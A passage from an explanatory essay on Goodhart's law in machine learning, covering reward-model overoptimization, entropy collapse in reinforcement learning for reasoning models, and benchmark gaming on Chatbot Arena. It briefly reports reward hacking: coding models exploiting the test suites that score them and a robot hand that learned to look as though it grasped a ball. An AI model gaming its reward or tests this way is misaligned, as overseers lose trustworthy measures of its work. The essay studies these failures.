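That experiment used models from the GPT-3 series, which are now old. Other researchers have since found the same rise and fall with newer models and other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that adjust the policy directly from comparisons, with no separate reward model. Its gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),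 describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning, direct methods and best-of-*n* selection.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data, which the 2022 experiment had left unclear. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and looked for the *n*, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. This peak reward grew roughly in proportion to √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If it were strictly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly.

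Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit for a simplified case in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, in nats, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 600 comparisons and *p* = 1, the second term is about 7.1, so moving the policy further than 7.1 nats does not raise the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, this point comes at about 13.3 nats.

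In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report a more troubling result about how engineers choose a reward model. The task was to write stories, and the reward models, or judges, were language models that gave their verdicts as text. They trained a gold judge of 32 billion parameters on Reddit users' votes on human-written stories, and it agreed with 79% of the votes it had not seen. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some gave a verdict immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

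At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the judges that gave immediate verdicts did. But when the researchers used the judges to train policies, the immediate-verdict judges produced the higher peak gold rating (calculated from pairwise contests, like a chess rating) in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. An untrained judge of the same size had brought its policy to 542 by that point.

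This does not prove that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The gold judge also gave immediate verdicts and came from the same family of models, so it may have favoured policies that similar judges had trained. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of outputs, it chose the output from a policy trained by an immediate-verdict judge 42 times, which is close to chance.

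Raychev and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing copies of a single reasoning judge saved during its training. The copy that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later copy that agreed 82.3% of the time. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization. If the newer result holds elsewhere, engineers cannot rely on that pattern, and a reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how far they can optimize a policy against it.

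### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures of proxies into four types. Gao and colleagues used these types to interpret their curves.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise, which makes a high score overstate the true value.

In *extremal* failure, optimization leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Suppose the true quality of an answer depends only on its length *L*, in hundreds of words, and equals 4*L* − *L*². Engineers train a reward model on answers of 50 to 150 words, and it learns the straight line 1 + 2*L*. Over that range, its error is at most 0.25. But quality peaks at 200 words while the score keeps rising, so a 400-word answer scores 9 even though its true quality is 0.

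*Causal* failure occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, for example. If a reward model rewards length, training can produce longer answers that contain no more information. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like regressional failure in their data.

*Adversarial* failure requires an agent that has its own goals and exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this kind of failure, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. Coding models that exploit the test suites used to score them are more likely examples.

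They attributed the eventual decline, and so most of *b*, to extremal failure. The proof by Aouad and colleagues supports this indirectly. To show that a policy can come close to their limit, they assumed a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing harder against such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward, because the proxy gives an average score to any answer the comparisons don't cover. The trained reward model in the example, by contrast, gives 9 points to an answer of a length that was not in its training data.

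### Why noise alone does not cause the fall

Regressional failure is the mildest of the four types, since random error as widely spread as the true value halves the gain but never reverses it. The halving follows from symmetry. Let the proxy score *U* be the sum of the true value *V* and an error *X*. Suppose that *V* and *X* are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a mean of zero. Among answers with a score of *u*, the expected value and the expected error must then be equal, since nothing distinguishes *V* from *X*. They also have to add up to *u*. Therefore

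$$E[V\mid U=u]=E[X\mid U=u]=\frac{u}{2}$$

If the variances differ, the share changes:

$$E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u$$

If the error in a learned reward has three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value is a quarter of the score, so it still rises as the score rises. Gao and colleagues pointed out that the gold reward in their experiment fell, so noise of this kind can't have been the only problem.

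Some errors in a proxy do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount, and so still ranks the answers correctly. It also summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues on the shapes the curve can take when people select among a model's answers. Besides the familiar rise and fall, these include steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. Whether an imperfect proxy leads to overoptimization therefore depends on where its errors lie.

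### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation changes if the error occasionally takes enormous values. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a common example, whereas the bell curve is light-tailed.

Suppose an answer has a proxy score 10 standard deviations above average. If value and error both follow the same bell curve, the most likely explanation is that each contributed 5, because two deviations of 5 are together far more probable than a single deviation of 10. If the error is heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is one huge error attached to an answer of ordinary quality. Selecting for even higher scores then finds answers that have larger errors but are no better.

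It matters whether value or error has the heavier tail. The equal split above relies only on symmetry, so it also holds when both have the same heavy-tailed distribution, as long as their averages exist.

As a safeguard, engineers often subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, proportional to how far the policy has moved from its starting point. They hope that a policy that stays close will not find the reward model's mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a heavy-tailed error defeats this safeguard too.

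A policy can exploit a rare mistake in the learned reward without moving far from the starting policy. Suppose training makes answers scoring at least *t* occur with probability 1/*t*. These answers add at least 1 to the average score, whatever *t* is. The table gives the KL divergence this requires when the starting policy's scores follow a standard bell curve, and when they have a heavy tail, exceeding *t* with probability 1/*t*³.

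| Score *t* | Frequency after training | KL divergence, bell curve (nats) | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.01 |

Under the bell curve, using more extreme answers to get the same gain in average score requires a larger change to the policy. Under the heavy tail, it requires less and less change, so the average score can rise without limit while the policy barely changes. If the true value is light-tailed, its average then stays close to that of the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their theorem the policy ends up no better than the original and may be no worse. They also proved that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

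They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model approximately followed a bell curve. Some results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but using the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails.

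If reward models have light tails, the theorem seems to imply that overoptimization should not happen. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because error and value are not independent. In the answer-length example, the error is (*L* − 1)², which is small for answers of about 100 words and grows just as the true quality starts to fall. Overoptimization can happen here without a heavy tail because the answers with the largest errors are also bad answers.

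Independence is therefore the assumption that most needs replacing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops it and grades the Goodhart effect by strength instead of treating it as either present or absent. This seems closer to the experiments, in which the same policy can do well against one reward model and badly against another. Even with a theorem that allows for dependence, engineers still have to measure how their own reward model's errors depend on quality, and they can do so only on answers that somebody has judged.

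### How well Goodhart's law fits

Overoptimization of a reward model matches Goodhart's own sentence better than most of the cases people cite for it. The observed statistical regularity is the agreement between the proxy and the gold reward on the starting policy's answers, and it collapses when engineers use it for control. Since the gold reward falls, this is not the harmless kind of collapse that happens when control works well.

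The mechanism differs, however, from most of what happened in Britain, where companies responded to new interest rates and banks found ways around the corset. When a reward model stays fixed during training, a given answer gets the same proxy score and the same gold score at the end as at the beginning. Training changes only how often the policy gives that answer, and it favours kinds of answers on which nobody had checked the proxy. The closest parallel is the Bank's equations for M3, which economists had fitted to years when the cartel kept one important difference in interest rates constant.

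Overoptimization requires neither cheating nor anyone who knows about the target, which separates it from Campbell's law. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy doesn't change at all, yet the gold reward still falls when *n* is large enough. Training does change the policy in whatever way raises its score, and some would compare this to people gaming a target, but a curve that a statistician fits to data changes in the same way.

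### Stopping early

The obvious remedy is to stop training when the gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. With the penalty, the policy stopped changing sooner, but at any given distance from the start its gold reward was no better than without one. Its proxy reward at that distance was higher, so the penalty made the proxy more misleading. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

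In practice, nobody can see the peak because there is no gold reward to plot. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This helps decide how much more divergence to allow as comparisons are added, but it doesn't give a safe number of nats. The rule contains the unknown share *p*, and they tested it by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed policy, not by training one. Reinforcement learning increases divergence much faster than best-of-*n*.

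Stopping too early also gives worse results. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with five strengths of the setting that keeps a policy near its starting point. The highest gold rating was below 400 with the strongest setting and 1,122 with the weakest. Within that range, they saw no sign that loosening the setting raised the proxy rating while lowering the gold rating.

Engineers could instead pay people to rate a small sample of answers at intervals during training, and stop when the ratings start to fall. Those ratings would serve the same purpose as the second test in the school study, as long as nobody trains the policy on them.

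### Several reward models at once

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust their scores less where they disagree. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one 6, 1 and 0. The strange answer has a higher average (2.3 against 2.0) but a lower minimum (0 against 1.9), so optimizing the lowest score favors the ordinary answer.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining scores from several reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-*n* sampling, there was no overoptimization with the lowest score or the penalized average. Averaging alone led to overoptimization when the researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong. In reinforcement learning, eliminating overoptimization also required a small KL penalty.

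Training several large models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less, in which one model has three separate final layers that each produce a score. This model reached a gold reward similar to that of three complete models.

Both versions depend on the reward models making different errors. If all three were trained on the same short answers and learned that longer is better, they will all give a 400-word answer a very high score, and the lowest score will be as wrong as the average. An ensemble removes errors caused by chance in training, but not errors caused by gaps in the data.

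### Fresh labels

New human judgements address those gaps. After some training, the engineers collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model on them, and continue training the policy. In the length example, people would now see answers of 300 and 400 words and rate them lower, so the new reward model could learn that quality falls beyond 200 words.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and *a* and *b* stay the same throughout, then

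$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k)$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a single round reaches its peak of 1.36 at *d* = 2.7. Four rounds over the same distance would give about 3.2. This is probably too optimistic, because every round begins on the steep early part of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. The formula also predicts that the gain grows without limit as rounds are added, but "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" says it can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, *k*. Because the formula leaves *a* unchanged, new labels would not, on that paper's interpretation, reduce the part of the problem that comes from noise.

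The simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold reward model to supply new labels over several rounds. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. The most robust method was to restart each round from the original policy and train it against the newest reward model, although this left less room to optimize.

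Sampling new answers from the policy throughout training may not keep the gold rating from falling if the judge that compares them stays the same. Raychev and colleagues trained this way on stories, and the gold rating still fell in some runs. In one setting, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line, so the gold judge evidently did not penalize the loss of variety much.

New labels can bring a reward model closer to the judges' preferences, but they can't correct the judges' mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. More labels from people who could not tell the difference would have reinforced the same behavior.

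## Reasoning models that trade variety for accuracy

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model. A program compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs its code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* and use it to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A longer or more charming answer gets no extra reward. A model can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning, but this reward is much closer to the true objective than a reward model's score.

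In most of these experiments, accuracy keeps rising, or at least doesn't fall. However, the models' answers become less varied, and some models begin to fail problems they could solve before training. These losses suggest that bad proxies aren't the only danger in heavy optimization, because if they were, this kind of training should be fairly safe.

### Entropy falls early

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming problems, chosen partly to stop the models from gaming the reward. In each round, a model made eight attempts at each of 512 problems. The researchers measured policy entropy at every *token* (a word or part of a word) and averaged the results.

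Entropy fell almost to zero unless the researchers took steps to preserve it. On average, 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%, so accuracy improved little in the last two-thirds of training.

One curve fitted the relationship between accuracy *R*, on a separate set of problems, and entropy *H*:

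$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

With the invented values *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, accuracy is about 26% at an entropy of 1 nat and 47% at 0.5 nats, and it reaches its maximum of 60% at zero entropy. As entropy falls, each additional percentage point of accuracy requires a larger drop in entropy, from about 0.018 nats when entropy is 1 nat to 0.05 nats when it is close to zero.

Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of models in the Qwen2.5 family and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. The curve's constants depended on the model and the training data, but hardly at all on which of three training algorithms they used. They acknowledged that researchers with other models or training data had seen different patterns, so the curve isn't universal.

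### How a correct method loses ground

A language model gives each possible choice a raw score, or *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an update changes a choice's logit by

$$\Delta z=\eta\,\pi A$$

where η is the step size, π is the probability of the choice and *A* is its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A choice that the model already makes often therefore gets a larger push than an equally good one that it makes rarely.

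Suppose a model solves a quadratic equation by factoring 60% of the time, by completing the square 30% of the time, and by guessing 10% of the time. Both methods always work and the guess is always wrong, so the average reward is 0.9. With a step size of 1, one update has these effects:

| Approach | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 60% | +0.1 | +0.06 | 61.4% |
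| Completing the square | 30% | +0.1 | +0.03 | 29.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | −0.9 | −0.09 | 8.8% |

Completing the square is never wrong, but it loses probability because factoring gains more. Over repeated updates, the model tends to lose methods that work but that it seldom uses.

Cui and colleagues, adapting an earlier proof, showed that the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{cov}(\ln\pi,\ \pi A)$$

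In the example, the covariance is about 0.024, and entropy falls by that amount, from 0.898 to 0.874 nats. Entropy can also rise. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 90% of the time, its answers become more varied as it learns, until the two are equally likely. But in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was higher on easier problems. The proof assumes that training can adjust each logit separately. This isn't true of a real network, but the measured changes in entropy followed the predicted pattern closely.

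*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the process as a feedback loop in which rewarding winning attempts leaves the model fewer alternatives to try. In one logged run of a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

### One attempt or 256

Less variety does no harm if the answers that disappear are the wrong ones. To find out what models lose, researchers let them try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* independent attempts is

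$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A hypothetical test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one solves only the first.

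Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared trained models with the base models from which training had started. One of their experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
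|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was nearly three times as accurate as the base model in a single attempt, but it solved about 43 fewer problems when both had 256 attempts at each. A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

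With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working for 25 problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

They wrote that base models consistently overtake trained ones, but their figures are more mixed. When they compared six training algorithms on an easier set of problems, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. The model trained with GRPO, the most common algorithm, fell behind the base model on those problems only after longer training, so reinforcement learning does not cause the loss immediately.

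Lower entropy explains only part of the trained model's weaker results over many attempts. Yue and colleagues raised its *temperature*, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Over many attempts, it then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model.

### Problems lost and problems gained

Some papers, including ProRL (2025), respond to this result by arguing that the models need longer training. Yue and colleagues had left open whether models trained on a much larger scale could overtake the base model. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) instead explains the result by what it calls negative interference. A model learns most from problems it can already solve, and what it learns can make it worse at others.

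Longer training on the same problems can reduce the range of problems a model solves while barely improving its accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average one-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

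Chen and colleagues think the cause is overtraining on problems that the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and that is its true success rate, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can make success more frequent, but it can hardly increase the number of problems solved within 256 attempts. Even in the first pass, most ordinary training is on such problems.

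They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. On difficult benchmarks, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's. Even ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it made a larger number of solvable problems unsolvable, which hid the gains in the overall figure. This is good evidence that the decline doesn't prove reinforcement learning teaches nothing new.

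Their argument slightly overstates what a single success shows, since a success can be lucky. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% will produce at least one success in eight attempts about 4% of the time, yet 256 attempts would solve it only about 72% of the time. Their proposed method estimates how much each problem can still add, rather than excluding every problem with a success. It improved average results for both small and large numbers of attempts.

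How much the lost solutions matter depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks one question and reads one answer is better off with the trained model. A mathematician whose software can check proofs automatically might prefer the base model, because she can discard 255 failures with little effort.

### Attempts too alike to learn from

Lost entropy can also make further training less effective. GRPO compares each attempt at a problem with the other attempts at it. If all eight attempts are the same, they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

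*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) examines models trained to imitate worked examples, some for too long, before reinforcement learning. The worst-affected model had gone through the examples almost six times. Its entropy fell from 0.013 nats at step 50 of reinforcement learning to 0.005 at step 200, and the share of problems it solved within ten attempts collapsed. The paper argues that such a model still has most of its solutions but seldom produces them.

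This is the closest evidence in these experiments for Bateson's idea that a system can use up its later capacity to change in making early gains. The danger also seems to depend on how often the model succeeds at the start. With a success rate of 8.3%, half of all groups of eight attempts contain no success, so they give the algorithm nothing to reinforce. The theory predicted no such collapse for a DeepSeek model in the same paper, which started with success rates of 35% to 41%.

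Neural networks can also suffer a more general *loss of plasticity*, in which a network trained on one task after another becomes worse at adapting to new information. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 and again in 2024, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) cites them among several groups that have studied it. Some networks can no longer fit new data, while others fit it but do badly on examples they haven't seen.

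*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports plasticity loss in small language models of 5 to 314 million parameters. The researchers trained the models on a series of other languages and then tested how well they could learn Vietnamese. Larger models kept their ability to learn for longer, but this time grew more slowly than model size, so size alone is unlikely to prevent the loss. Plasticity also declined when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training. The largest model was about a hundredth the size of the largest that Cui and colleagues trained, so applying the result to current systems is a considerable extrapolation.

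This design resembles the two-stress experiment that Bateson described in 1963, and the result is roughly what he would have expected. But lost flexibility may be easier to restore in networks than in the organisms he was writing about. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports that raising the learning rate again, so that each update changes the network more, can restore many of the conditions that help a network learn early in training.

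Loss of plasticity and loss of entropy are different problems. A model with low entropy has trouble learning from its own attempts because they are too similar, but it may still learn from examples written by others. A network that has lost plasticity has trouble learning from any source. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) blurs this difference by listing "learning plasticity" among the things that a lower limit on entropy preserves. Such a limit keeps a model's attempts varied, but varied attempts don't by themselves show that the model can still learn a new task.

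### Keeping entropy up

Several methods keep entropy from collapsing, and some of them also raise final accuracy. Cui and colleagues tried two that restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, since these lower entropy most. Clip-Cov ignores a random selection of such tokens in the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the most extreme ones. An older method, Clip-Higher, lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in a single update. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

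| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| With Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| With Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| With KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov improved the score on every benchmark for both models. When the model under ordinary training had almost no entropy left, the one trained with KL-Cov had more than ten times as much. The gain for the larger model is substantial, but these results come from the method's inventors. Clip-Higher added little for the smaller model, and *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that Clip-Higher prevents the entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance.

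A stricter test is to keep entropy at its level before training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model by adding a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below that level. Accuracy rose, although under Cui's formula it should have stayed near its starting level. On the 2024 competition problems, it finished higher than in an ordinary run, where entropy collapsed.

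This is a neat example of Goodhart's law, because the relationship between accuracy and entropy broke down when researchers controlled entropy. Cui and colleagues had claimed it only for training without such intervention, so their fitted curves may still be right. But the ceiling they predicted is a limit on ordinary training, and models do not always have to pay for accuracy with entropy. (Cui and colleagues would agree, since they designed two methods to escape the ceiling.)

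Jin and colleagues also found that entropy correlated only weakly with average accuracy on most benchmarks, though the correlation was strongly negative (−0.89) on a programming test. On three of the five mathematics benchmarks, entropy had a moderate positive correlation (0.46 to 0.59) with success within 64 attempts. This fits the idea that variety is most useful to somebody who can try many times.

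Entropy is itself a proxy for useful variety, and training can raise it too much. A large entropy bonus makes entropy rise rapidly, while a small one has no effect. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can keep its entropy high by choosing at random among tokens that look plausible but lead to invalid reasoning. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao found that rewarding entropy can also make training fail on control tasks that need precise actions.

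Developers can instead reward the kind of variety they want. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a method that gives a bonus for final answers the model has rarely tried, so rewording the same solution would earn nothing extra. According to the survey, the method reduces entropy collapse and makes the model's reasoning more accurate.

### Whether this is what Bateson meant

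The link to Bateson is an inference. Chen and colleagues mention Goodhart when reviewing earlier work on overoptimization, and Yue and colleagues cite nothing by Bateson. Still, the resemblance goes beyond his comparison of flexibility with entropy. The reward is accurate, nobody is cheating, and the training gives developers more of something they really want, but it leaves the model with fewer alternatives and, in some cases, less ability to improve.

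Bateson's acrobat, who needs his arms free but doesn't need a loose wire, also has a rough parallel in reasoning models. *ERR+* (2026) summarizes a 2025 finding that training on only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy works as well as training on all of them, or better. At these tokens, a solution could go in several directions. Elsewhere, the model can be almost certain of the next word without losing anything.

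The main objection is that low entropy may simply be competence. Somebody who has learned to solve quadratic equations no longer tries ten methods, and nobody calls that a loss of flexibility. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) even improved models by lowering entropy directly, using one problem without its answer and ten training steps. The gains matched or exceeded those from training on thousands of examples.

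But competence can't be the whole explanation. Jin and colleagues found that ordinary training made a model more confident in both its right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. A model that had only become more competent would have grown more confident only in its right answers. Competence also makes it hard to explain why some correct solutions disappeared in Yue's experiments.

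A stronger objection is that the loss of variety can be reversed. New Brunswick could not go back to the forest of 1951, but a developer can load a copy of the model saved before the damage. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, returning to the fifth pass would lower one-attempt accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and recover 4.6 points over 256 attempts. In Yue's experiment, going back from step 450 to step 150 would lose 3.2 points and recover 4.4. However, the developer must have kept the copy and measured the loss, which the usual one-attempt score would not show.

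A model is also only one part of the society that uses it. A laboratory with a very rigid model can still run the base model beside it, train another, or ask a mathematician. Society's flexibility would shrink only if people stopped maintaining the alternatives and came to depend on models that had all narrowed in the same way. The entropy of a single model can't show whether that is happening.

As with the step counter, much depends on the choice of true objective. If developers want the best single answer, the loss of other solutions in Yue's experiment is a side effect. If they want a model that can solve as many problems as possible, or one that can keep learning, a defender of the single mechanism can call one-attempt accuracy a poor proxy. Even then, the checker would have graded each answer accurately. The fault would lie in scoring answers one at a time when the developers wanted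 a property of the whole range of answers the model could give.

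## Coding models and benchmarks whose scores stop meaning what they did

The checkers in the reasoning experiments graded nearly every answer correctly, but many of the scores that developers publish or train on are easier to raise without improving the model. Companies compete for places on public *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and they have money and reputation at stake, much as Campbell's police departments did. A model can also pass a test without doing the task, even though it doesn't have these incentives.

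### Twenty-seven entries from one company

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength *s* and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

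The published ratings put these strengths on a logarithmic scale like the one for chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that a few large companies entered several versions of a model privately, and that only the version a company chose to release got a public score. Google had 10 private versions on the site between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. University laboratories had none. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

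Choosing the highest of several models' scores is best-of-*n* sampling applied to whole models instead of answers, so the winning score is partly luck. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers' simulation suggested bigger gains, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

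Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that the gap between the identical copies was no larger than chance would explain. That seems right, since each rating had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Four times as many votes would halve that excess. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

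Luck is therefore a small and mostly temporary problem. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the ratings, distinguishes luck from real differences between versions and argues that helping to find the best version is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good argument if the version that Arena's voters like best is also the best one for other people. With Llama 4, the version the voters liked wasn't the one other people could download. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

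The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. Willison was disappointed that Arena's public replies did not address the incentive companies have to build versions for the leaderboard when they can enter dozens and show only the winner.

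Companies also receive the questions that visitors ask their models, and they can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the data. To measure how much training on this data helps, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data in the mixture. They compared each copy with a model from Meta on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

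| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain did not carry over to the second test, much as the third-graders' gains on Test B did not carry over to Test C. The comparison is looser, though, because MMLU measures knowledge and ArenaHard measures how well a model answers open questions, so a model could really have improved at one and not the other. Arena also objected that another language model, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers.

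The companies clearly had the motive and the means that Campbell's first law requires. How far they distorted the ranking is less certain, because no outsider has seen the scores of the unreleased versions.

### Tests that fail correct programs

A benchmark can also mislead without anybody trying to raise a score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and must write a repair that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers check 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and discard the bad ones. In six months the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

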